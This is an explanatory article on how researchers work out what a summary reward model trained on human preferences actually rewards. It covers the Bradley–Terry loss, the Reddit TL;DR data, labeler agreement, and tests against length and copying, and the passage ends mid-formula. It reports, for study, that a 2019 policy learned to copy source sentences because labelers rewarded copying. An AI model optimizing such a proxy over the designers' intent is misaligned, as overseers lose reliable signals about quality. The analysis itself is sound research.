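# How to find out what a summary reward model rewards

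## How a reward model for summaries is trained and what its score means

A reward model for summaries is a neural network that takes a text and a summary of it and returns one number, the score. To train it, researchers have people read two summaries of the same text and pick the better one, then adjust the network until the picked summaries tend to get the higher scores. They then use the scores to further train the policy, which is the model that writes the summaries, to write summaries that score highly. With this method, nobody has to spell out what makes a summary good. But the trained reward model contains no list of what it rewards, so anyone who wants to know whether it rewards accuracy, length or a certain tone has to investigate.

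### The posts and the pairs

Much of this work uses one dataset of posts from the discussion site Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train reward models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started from about 3 million posts, removed duplicates, and kept only forums that a general reader can follow. They also dropped posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and, to limit the effect of summary length on judged quality, kept only posts whose own summary had between 24 and 48 tokens. That left 123,169 posts, of which they held back about 5% for validation. A single forum, r/relationships, supplies 54% of the training posts, and about two thirds concern relationships in some way, so findings about what a TL;DR reward model rewards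 are largely about summaries of people's troubles with partners and families.

The reference summaries are the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers to choose between two summaries, either a reference summary and one from several generations of their own models, or two model summaries. The paper reports 64,832 such comparisons, most judged by only one labeler.

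One pair, drawn at random, shows what a choice involves. A vet assistant writes that only a product called Comfortis controls the fleas on the family's dogs, and worries that it may be harming the dogs. Summary A wrongly lists Comfortis among the products to which fleas are becoming resistant, but mentions the wish not to harm the dogs. Summary B calls Comfortis no long-term solution and asks for information about it, without giving the reason for the worry. Both are 33 words long. The labeler has to weigh an error in A against an omission in B, along with differences in phrasing. The labeler also marks a degree of confidence, but the training loss uses only which summary was preferred, not how confident the labeler was or why they chose it.

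### The loss and the reading it implies

The reward model begins as a language model pretrained to predict the next token in a large body of text. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write TL;DR summaries. They then added a new output layer with random weights, which turns the network's final internal state into one number, and trained the model for one pass over the preference pairs. Their main reward models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

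Write r(x, y) for the score of summary y of post x. If the labeler preferred A to B, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two summaries get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other and rises to 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Once the preferred summary scores far higher, the loss is close to 0 and can barely fall further, so the pair hardly affects training any more.

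The formula comes from a statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Each item has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Replace each strength by e^r, divide through by the numerator, and the result is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ).

Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable. If two summaries' scores differ by 0.5, a labeler would pick the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time. This rises to about 73% for a gap of 1.0 and about 88% for a gap of 2.0. Each extra point multiplies the odds of picking the higher-scoring summary by e, or roughly 2.7.

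Real scores can be much further apart than that. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the OpenAI pipeline with published code and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It uses the released training split, which has 92,858 pairs, more than the count in the 2020 paper. The paper lists scores for several summaries of one post, by a man who has fallen for a friend while living with his girlfriend. The largest reward model gives −1.66 to the reference summary and 2.87 to a summary from a policy trained on reward. By the formula, this gap of 4.53 means a 99% chance that a labeler would choose the policy's summary.

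The 99% is calculated from the formula rather than measured. Huang and colleagues plotted the gap between two summaries' scores against how often the model agreed with the labeler about which was better. Larger gaps went with higher accuracy, but the points did not lie on the sigmoid curve. The researchers suspect this is because the validation set contains 241 pairings of summary sources, while the training set contains 47. The order of two scores is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage implied by their difference.

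The output layer produces a number at every token, but training uses only the number at the end-of-text marker, which is the score. The earlier numbers are almost always negative (in one summary with a final score of 0.65, they begin at −4.87), and they don't show how each word changed the model's estimate.

The percentages can also be wrong because some preferences can't be captured by scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Fitting still produces scores, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry form, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each text appeared in the training comparisons. The mix of texts in the TL;DR data was partly accidental, since Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at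 the time. Some part of any score gap may reflect that mix.

### Which scores can be compared

Take a reward model r and build another from it by adding an amount c(x) that depends on the post and on nothing else. For any two summaries of that post,

[ r(x, A) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, B) + c(x) ] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The added amount cancels when one summary's score is subtracted from the other's. The loss depends only on these differences, so it is the same for both models on every pair. A model could give ten extra points to every summary of a post about relationships and none to summaries of posts about dogs, and its loss would not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device.

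The general result comes from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which examines what a given kind of data leaves undetermined about a reward function even when the data is unlimited. In the relevant setting, an agent moves through a series of states and a person compares complete runs. The paper proves that such comparisons, with Bradley–Terry noise in the person's choices, determine the total reward of every possible run up to one shared constant. All runs share the constant because the person may compare runs that start from different states. TL;DR labelers compare only summaries of the same post, so each post can have its own constant.

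Skalse and colleagues add that the size of a gap between two scores, not just its sign, can be recovered only because labelers' choices are assumed to be noisy. If labelers always made the same choice on a pair, the data would determine only the order of the scores, and one could change the scores freely as long as that order stayed the same. The fitting procedure uses how often people disagree about a pair to decide how far apart to put the two scores.

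The undetermined constant c(x) does no harm when you pick the best of several summaries of one post, because it shifts all their scores equally. It is harmless in training a policy for the same reason. But it can distort comparisons between average scores over different posts. Stiennon and colleagues make one such comparison to justify their length filter. The summaries they removed scored on average more than 0.5 lower than those they kept, which they translate into being about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred. The two groups belong to different posts, so the comparison holds if the post constants have about the same average in both groups. That is plausible, but the loss does not ensure it. Stiennon and colleagues also shift all scores so that reference summaries average zero, which removes one overall constant but not the differences between posts.

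In the reproduction, training determined the overall level of the scores only loosely. Huang and colleagues trained each size of model with four random seeds. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the mean score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while accuracy at ranking summaries varied by 0.3 of a percentage point.

Comparing summaries of different posts would fix the constants relative to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the two texts in a pair don't mathematically have to answer the same prompt, and tests training on pairs from different prompts. For summaries, a labeler would have to decide whether one summary of the flea post is better than another person's summary of a wedding post. The TL;DR dataset has no such judgments, so differences in score between summaries of the same post are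 the most reliable evidence of what raises the score.

### Two gaps between intent and score

The designers' intent is what they wanted summaries to be like, as far as they wrote it down or would endorse it. It reaches the score through the labelers' choices, and the score can depart from it in two ways. First, labelers may choose by a standard that the designers do not share. In an earlier OpenAI project, labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers closely. Second, the network may match the labelers' choices by relying on something that mattered little to them. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this problem too, noting that the reward model has limited capacity and was trained on a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries.

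A preference that comes from the labelers needs a different fix from one that the network picked up in training as a stand-in for something else. If a reward model gives high scores to long summaries because labelers like them, better instructions might help. If labelers don't care about length and the network has learned to use it as a stand-in for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary contains), the instructions were fine and the pairs were not varied enough.

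The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on pairs held out of training, which is the share of pairs where it gives the higher score to the summary the labeler preferred. Huang and colleagues report 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for their three model sizes. A property is spurious if it raises the score although the designers did not want it rewarded for its own sake. When a spurious property and a wanted one occur together in the data, accuracy cannot show which of them the model rewards.

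Two reward models can score summaries on different features and still have similar accuracy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose labelers pick the summary with better coverage in 75% of pairs, and that summary is also the longer one in 90% of pairs, regardless of which one the labeler picks. A model that scored only coverage, and did so perfectly, would be right 75% of the time. A model that only counted words would be right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, of the time. That five-point gap is smaller than the one between the smallest and largest models in the reproduction, so an observer who saw 70% could not tell whether a model was counting words or scoring coverage imperfectly. More held-out pairs of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not resolve this ambiguity. If longer summaries always had better coverage, the two models would have the same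 accuracy.

Huang and colleagues compared their summary reward models' rankings with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about 40% of the time and the middle-sized one 73%, although their accuracies on human choices differed by only four percentage points. GPT-3.5 is not an authority on summaries, but such a large gap in agreement makes it very unlikely that the two models reward the same things.

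A more direct demonstration needs pairs in which the better summary is the shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that shortened them. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher in 62.6% of these cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%. The model's validation accuracy approached that of a single human.

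### How reward models are built and used now

The recipe has changed little since 2020. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still treats the Bradley–Terry reward model as the most common kind, with the same loss, a small linear layer applied to the last token's internal state, and a single pass over the data. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss to reflect how strongly people preferred one answer, then dropped it in the next version after the gains shrank. Lambert's book is one author's account, drawn mostly from open research, and it covers chat and general instruction-following far more than summaries.

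The training process around the reward model has changed more. Training on human preferences is now one stage among several, and Lambert associates it mainly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics or code, developers can often check an answer and base the reward on the result. Other reward models estimate whether an answer will turn out correct, or grade each step of the reasoning, though a 40-token summary has no obvious equivalent of those steps.

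A developer can also give a language model instructions, a question and two answers, and ask it to explain which answer is better. Sources disagree about how well this works. Lambert writes that such judges tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks for the task, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes them as more accurate and more interpretable. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites earlier work in which scalar reward models did not reliably predict the quality of the policies trained on them. Judges that only compare answers are awkward to use as a training reward because, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes, they give no independent score for a single answer.

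Rubrics avoid that problem. A person or a language model writes criteria for the task, a judge scores the answer on each one, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = Σ w(k) · s(c(k), x, y), where w(k) is the weight on criterion c(k) and s is the judge's score. One can then read what the designers meant to reward and see how much each criterion contributed. But each score usually comes from another language model, so someone still has to find out what raises the score for "accuracy".

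A model of the 2020 type has no written criteria to read. Its loss and output layer resemble those of current scalar reward models, so the methods researchers developed for examining it should carry over fairly well. Its data consist of short Reddit posts, summaries with a tight length limit, and candidate text from a few dozen sources, which do not represent current practice. A result about which properties such a model rewards would therefore need fresh testing before anyone applied it to a reward model for chat.

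## What the designers asked for and what labelers chose

Labelers worked from written instructions, which the reward model never receives. Stiennon and colleagues published the instructions, agreement rates and some of the hard cases for the TL;DR models, so outsiders can compare those labelers' choices with the instructions fairly closely.

### The written criteria

Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment. By "good" they meant that the summary faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read the post. They gave labelers six criteria, with more weight on those nearer the top:

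1. Essence: whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: whether a reader can follow it easily.
3. Accuracy: whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose: whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: whether it is short and to the point.
6. Style: whether its style matches the post's.

The researchers put the criteria in order but told labelers that no fixed rules governed the trade-offs and that they would learn to make them through practice and feedback, so part of the intent was never written down. The wording of the third criterion also doesn't separate omission from fabrication, since a summary that leaves out half the post and one that adds made-up details both fail to contain the same information as the post.

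The researchers separated these faults in another set of instructions, for labelers to rate single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary with even one minor statement that isn't in the post can score at most 5 on accuracy. A 4 on coverage means the summary is missing at least one important piece of information. The researchers used these ratings to evaluate finished policies, not to train the reward model.

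The ratings still give a hint about what labelers valued. Across policies, coverage scores correlated strongly with overall scores, on both Reddit posts and news articles. Coherence could explain little of the difference in overall scores because every policy scored high on it. But better policies tend to improve in several ways at once, so the correlation doesn't establish that a labeler comparing two summaries of one post would pick the fuller one.

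### How often people agreed

When comparing pairs of summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Guessing would give 50% agreement. The margins overlap, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Over the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

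Some of the disagreement was noise. On pairs judged by several people, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that their disagreements often came from overlooked details rather than fixed differences in taste, though they may also have talked each other into agreement. The team still chose to collect most of its labels on new pairs instead of repeat judgments.

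### A pair that split the labelers

The paper also includes a pair on which labelers disagreed, which the researchers chose from ten to show accuracy and coverage diverging. A woman planning her wedding writes that she will look at dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid that she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her mother-in-law. She also can't get her bridal party together, because her best friend lives out of state and her sister, whom she isn't close to, expects to be maid of honor.

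In summary A, the post's writer has doubts about whether to try on dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B covers only her belief that she will turn into a blubbering baby and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues judge A inaccurate because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They judge B entirely accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

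The written criteria support either choice. Essence, listed first, favors A, and accuracy, listed third, favors B. On the rating scales, A could get no more than 5 for accuracy, and B would lose points on coverage for leaving out the bridal party. Neither summary mentions the mother's absence, arguably the most important fact in the post.

If four in seven labelers prefer summary A to summary B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score above B's by ln(4/3), or about 0.29 points. A training set with one label per pair would record only which summary that one labeler chose. Over thousands of such pairs, the model learns a rate at which extra coverage makes up for an error. Nobody wrote that rate down, and it depends on what most labelers do and on which trade-offs appear in the pairs.

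### The labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the earlier OpenAI project with the overrated summaries, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained summary policies on human choices and got what they called "smart copiers".

They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Labelers from the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. The reward model's loss assumes that they pick summary b with probability

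P(b) = e^(r(x, b)) / Σ e^(r(x, i)), summing over the four summaries i.

With two summaries instead of four, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The main policies used 60,000 labels each. The researchers collected most of these while the policy was training, and retrained the reward model as new labels came in. Their short instructions described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one as one that includes information that isn't in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers also gave labelers about 100 example comparisons to learn from.

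The trained policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR posts and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail, a dataset of news articles whose reference summaries are the "highlights" from the news sites. Labelers liked the results. For the final evaluation, three of them voted on each of 1,024 texts per dataset:

| Summaries from | Compared with | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
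| Trained policy | Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Trained policy | Model that only imitates reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| First three sentences of the text | Reference summaries | 97% | 89% |
| First three sentences of the text | Trained policy | 55% | 60% |

Labelers almost always chose a text's first three sentences over the human-written summary, even though copying them takes no understanding of the text. The copied sentences also did slightly better than the policy trained on 60,000 labels.

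Ziegler and colleagues looked for signs that the policy copied selectively. Its TL;DR summaries opened with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". For news, the rate fell from 77.6% to 1.4% when the article opened with a label and a colon. The policy therefore skipped uninformative openings, but GPT-2 also skipped them before any training on reward, so the policy could have inherited the habit. The researchers concluded that they could not show that the reward model did anything smarter than reward copying. The test doesn't rule that out either, because GPT-2 rarely copied the opening of any post, so its avoidance of greetings is only weak evidence that the policy inherited the habit.

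One defense of the copying is that it kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the copying policy's summaries per dataset and found 26 accurate for TL;DR and 29 for news. For the model that only imitated reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. A third policy, which started from that imitation model and was then trained on reward, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on news, and only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. These models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running separate sentences together. Labelers preferred the copying policy to the third policy in 80% of TL;DR cases and 74% of news cases. That was a reasonable choice, since the instructions penalized invention and did not discourage copying.

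The defense doesn't explain why the reference summaries lost so heavily. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers mainly checked for copying, which is quick because it is easy to see whether a sentence appears in the source, and that the researchers' quality control had not caught this. They inferred this from the results and did not observe labelers at work. The agreement figures are consistent with it. When picking the best of four TL;DR summaries, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time but with labelers only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. (The main text gives 46% for researchers and labelers, but the paper's detailed breakdown assigns that figure to labelers agreeing with each other.) In 2020 that gap between researchers and labelers was gone.

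### What changed in 2020

Collecting labels during training had made quality control harder, because the reward model might train on a poor labeler's answers before anyone noticed the problem. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches and retrained between them. They also took over much of the supervision. New labelers went through paid training in which, for some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept only people who met thresholds for speed and agreement, and later dismissed the weakest. They answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and used a pool of shared questions to track how well labelers agreed.

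Two of the changes work directly against a copying shortcut. Labelers were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. They also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post, which brings out ambiguities that a reader who has already read the post would miss.

Labelers' preference for copied text seems to have disappeared on Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying baselines did poorly with their labelers on TL;DR, where a post's first three sentences had won 97% of comparisons a year earlier. Better labeling is probably part of the reason, but the researchers had also changed which posts they kept and how long summaries could be. Comparing the policies gives even weaker evidence about the effect of labeling, because the 2020 policies started from a model that already imitated reference summaries. In 2019, that starting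 point alone had cut whole-sentence copying on TL;DR from 71% to 6%. The six criteria also do not penalize copying, since a sentence copied from the post is accurate and matches the post's style.

### When the reference summaries were at fault

The better-trained labelers still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its reference summary, giving the openings an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality and the references 5.54. Part of the gap comes from length, since the openings averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and longer summaries got higher coverage scores. Stiennon and colleagues estimated with a linear regression that the openings would score 5.68 at the references' length, which is still slightly higher.

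They then read a sample of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference summary, and in 7 cases they had preferred the reference by a similar margin. Of the 20 reference summaries that lost, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 contained information that the article did not. This is likely because news sites often write the highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. Labelers had only the article, so facts from outside it looked made up to them. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and found that they made sense.

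This suggests another explanation for part of the 2019 result. Labelers who preferred copied news text to the highlights may have been correctly applying the instructions to faulty reference summaries. This explanation can't account for the 97% on Reddit posts, where the posters wrote the reference summaries themselves. But disagreement with a human-written reference doesn't alone show that the labelers are wrong.

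### Inferring criteria from choices

Other researchers have tried to work out from ratings and votes what people's judgments depend on. The most relevant evidence comes from Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, who worked only with summaries, from two news datasets and one of dialogues. They compared four ways of asking people to judge summaries, including one of their own design that leaves little room for taste. The researchers split each reference summary into small facts, and crowd workers decide for each fact whether a new summary contains it. The score is the share of facts present, and a second version multiplies this share by

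e^(min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|) / α)),

where |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words. The factor is 1 for summaries no longer than the reference and shrinks for longer ones. The researchers set α so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with length. Agreement between workers on the resulting summary scores was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections.

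When people instead judged a summary against the source text, with no reference, their ratings had almost no correlation with ratings based on the reference. Their ratings did correlate strongly with what Liu and colleagues call input-agnostic preference, which is how much people like a summary regardless of what its source says. That preference had a strong positive correlation with length. OpenAI's labelers also judged summaries against the source with no designated reference, so their choices may also reflect this preference.

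It is unclear how serious this warning is. The near-zero correlation with reference-based ratings may be partly due to poor references, since one of the datasets Liu and colleagues used was CNN/Daily Mail, whose highlights turned out to be poor. The correlation with input-agnostic preference is harder to explain away, although readers might like a clear summary whether or not they know the source. OpenAI's labelers also had far more training than typical crowd workers, and the length limits on TL;DR summaries gave them less room to favor longer summaries than news summaries do.

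Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked more directly at accuracy. Only one of their three datasets consists of summaries, of news articles. The others are product descriptions and how-to answers, and the main results pool all three. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, mostly model outputs, from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then fitted

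overall score ≈ constant − Σ w(k) · e(k),

where e(k) is 1 if error k is present and w(k) is how far that error lowers the score. They used lasso regression, which pushes small weights to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusing to answer had the largest, while false statements and misrepresentations of the source weighed much less.

One reading is that people care little about accuracy. Another, with some support from the rest of the study, is that they fail to notice errors. Workers agreed least about factual errors (0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and such noise tends to shrink a regression weight even when the property matters. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked a subset of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowd workers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text.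 Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68), though the researchers point out that better answers might simply sound more assertive.

Both studies began with a list of properties to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the list from the data, using sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a text's internal representation as a few items from a large learned dictionary). The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those people express in it. If paired summaries in TL;DR rarely differ in tone, for example, the labels contain almost no information about tone, and the reward model's response to tone will come from somewhere else, such as pretraining.

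Movva and colleagues' findings come from LMArena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. They found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The votes accurately reflected what users liked, but a developer who trained on them unchanged would have got a less safe model.

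### Why a faithful reward model can miss the intent

Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal, which developers use because they cannot write down exactly what they want. A reward model can reproduce the proxy perfectly and still reward the wrong things.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that summary A is fuller than B but contains a false statement that only 30% of labelers notice. Those who notice choose B, and the rest choose A. The researchers know about the error and would always choose B. A reward model that fits the labelers perfectly scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. On held-out pairs of this kind, it matches the labelers' choices 70% of the time, while a model that scores B higher, as the researchers would, matches them 30% of the time, so the usual accuracy check would favor the model that gives the higher score to the summary with the error.

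Asking labelers for their reasons might reveal such a problem. The survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) recommends collecting reasons along with rankings to reduce bias, and explanations helped Stiennon and colleagues understand the news ratings. But labelers can't report errors they didn't notice, and Hosking and colleagues doubt that people's justifications fully reveal their biases.

Collecting more labels does not help here either. If three labelers judge the pair independently and the majority decides, B wins only when at least two of them notice the error, which happens about 22% of the time. Pooling labels brought labelers closer to the researchers in 2020 because much of their disagreement was random. When most labelers make the same mistake, pooling makes it more common in the final labels. Labelers would have to judge differently, for instance by checking each statement in a summary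 against the post before choosing.

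## Correlating scores with measurable properties

The simplest way to find out what a trained reward model rewards is to collect many summaries, measure some property of each, and check how well that property predicts the score. This requires no access to the network's internals and no new text. But a property can predict the score without affecting it. For example, longer summaries tend to cover more of the post, so length can predict the score even if the model rewards only coverage.

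### Agreement within pairs from one policy

Stiennon and colleagues turned each property into a rule for choosing between two summaries of a post. The rule for length, for example, picks the longer one. They then counted how often the rule picked the summary that the reward model scored higher, or the one that a labeler preferred. A rule with no connection to the score would match it 50% of the time. Both summaries in a pair came from the same policy with the same sampling settings. Otherwise, if one policy wrote longer and better summaries than another, length would look predictive even if it had no effect.

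They tested three properties besides length. Copying is the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares with its post, in order, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference summary. Log probability measures how likely the summary is under a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. The table gives agreement in percent, plus or minus one standard error, for the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model and for labelers.

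| The rule picks the summary that | Compared with | Imitation policy, 1.3B | Imitation policy, 6.7B | Policy trained on reward, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | Reward model | 54.3 ± 2.3 | 60.3 ± 1.1 | 59.8 ± 2.2 |
| | Labelers | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 |
| copies more | Reward model | 55.5 ± 2.2 | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 53.4 ± 2.2 |
| | Labelers | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 |
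| has higher ROUGE | Reward model | 59.2 ± 2.3 | 58.4 ± 1.2 | 54.5 ± 2.1 |
| | Labelers | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 |
| is more probable (6.7B model) | Reward model | 61.5 ± 2.2 | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 44.7 ± 2.1 |
| | Labelers | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 |

The reward model agreed with labelers 70.8%, 69.7% and 62.3% of the time on the three policies, more often than any of the rules did. So it had learned something about the labelers' choices that none of these properties captures alone. Copying, which may have driven the labelers' choices in 2019, is a weak predictor here.

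On two of the three policies, the reward model chose the longer summary more often than labelers did, by 3.4 and 4.0 percentage points. Labelers' random errors could produce such a gap even if the model doesn't reward length more than people do, because those errors pull labelers' agreement with any rule toward 50%. On the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation policy, two labelers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If each departs from a shared underlying preference independently and at a fixed rate, a labeler matches that preference on about 82% of pairs. Labelers chose the longer summary 56.9% of the time, which would then correspond to about 61% for the shared preference. The reward model chose it 60.3% of the time, about as often as a model that had learned exactly the shared preference would.

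That calculation is crude, since labelers surely err more on hard pairs than on easy ones. Pooled judgments would be a better test, but Stiennon and colleagues had few. The length rule matched the pooled choice of at least three labelers 60.6% (±4.0), 55.0% (±5.1) and 80.0% (±8.9) of the time on the three policies. These figures are too imprecise to decide the matter. The better evidence that the model over-rewards length is still that it failed to reward many of the edits that improved a summary by shortening it.

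Each additional token lowers a summary's log probability, so the log-probability rule usually picks the shorter summary. It agreed with the length rule on only 26% to 30% of pairs. Yet on both imitation policies, the reward model agreed with each rule more often than chance. The effects of length and log probability partly cancel, so the separate agreement rates probably understate how strongly each property is associated with the score when the other is held fixed. On the policy trained on reward, the more probable summary tended to score lower, perhaps only because it was shorter. Copying has no such tie to length, since the copying and length rules agreed on 48% to 51% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

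### The same test on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also applied the reward model, which they had trained only on judgments of Reddit summaries, to pairs of news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time (±1.3), about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9% ±4.3).

That is a good result for transfer, but 66.9% is not the most that a model could achieve. On the same assumption of independent errors, a model that knew the labelers' shared preference would agree with a single labeler about 79% of the time. And always picking the longer news summary already matched labelers 62.4% of the time (±1.4), so the network did only about four points better than a rule that measures length. The reward model's own choice was the longer summary in 64.7% of pairs. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as the agreement between labelers and the smaller reward model.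 Its detailed table has 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length.)

Length could matter more in news because summary lengths can vary more. The news-trained policy's summaries averaged 300 characters with a standard deviation of 103, while the Reddit-trained policies' summaries of the same articles varied by only about 30 characters. The model compares better with length on the few news pairs that have several judgments, matching the pooled choice in 80.0% of them (±6.1), against 57.5% for length (±7.7). So the reward model probably responds to something besides length in news summaries, though the agreement rates don't show what.

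### How coverage can make length look rewarded

Take 100 summaries of one post, with invented numbers. Half of them cover two of the post's key points and half cover four. The reward model gives 1 point to the first kind and 2 points to the second, and nothing else affects the score. Covering more usually takes more words:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Covers two points (score 1) | 40 | 10 |
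| Covers four points (score 2) | 10 | 40 |

The long summaries average 1.8 points and the short ones 1.2. A researcher who measured only length would find that long summaries score 0.6 points higher, although adding words without adding coverage would not raise the score.

To control for coverage, the researcher compares only summaries that cover the same number of points. Long and short summaries both score 1 when they cover two points and 2 when they cover four, so the apparent effect of length disappears. A regression of the score on length and coverage gives the same answer and can include many properties at once.

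Now suppose coverage is measured by a rater who misjudges one summary in five, at random. The rater marks 50 summaries as covering four points. Of these, 34 are long, and 32 of them actually cover four points. The other 16 are short, and only 8 of them do. The long summaries have an average score of 1.94 and the short ones 1.50, a gap of 0.44. The gap is the same among summaries marked as covering two points, so controlling for measured coverage has removed only about a quarter of the false effect of length. A regression would give length and measured coverage equal weights of 0.44, because length in this example indicates true coverage exactly as reliably as the rater does. Collecting more summaries would not remove this bias.

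Actual raters may well be this unreliable. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested how well several language models judge whether a summary is attributable to its source article, using 7,793 human-labeled examples. The models matched the human labels roughly 70% to 74% of the time, and a dedicated metric trained on this kind of judgment did better. Human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the mismatch is noise in the human labels. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, far more often than with people, so agreement between two machine raters is weak evidence that either is right. Gehrmann notes that another study with a similar setup found that language models did better than dedicated metrics, so it is still unclear which kind of rater is better.

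Strong correlations between properties make their effects hard to separate. If every summary with four points were long and every other one short, no regression could separate length from coverage. Weaker correlations make the estimates noisier. The usual measure of this added noise is the variance inflation factor, V = 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a property's variation that the other properties predict. The standard error grows by the square root of V, so at R² = 0.8 it is about 2.2 times as large as it would be with unrelated properties. Scoring more summaries can offset this. Dropping one of the correlated properties also reduces the noise, but the regression then attributes its effect to the remaining properties.

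None of this can correct the agreement rates for TL;DR, because none of the four properties measures coverage or accuracy. Gehrmann makes a related criticism of the 2020 comparison, that it included ROUGE but none of the metrics for similarity of meaning that already existed.

### Controlling for length in labelers' choices

Stiennon and colleagues did use regression to control for length when they compared policies. They fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices,

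log( P / (1 − P) ) = a(A) − a(B) + β · log( length of A / length of B ),

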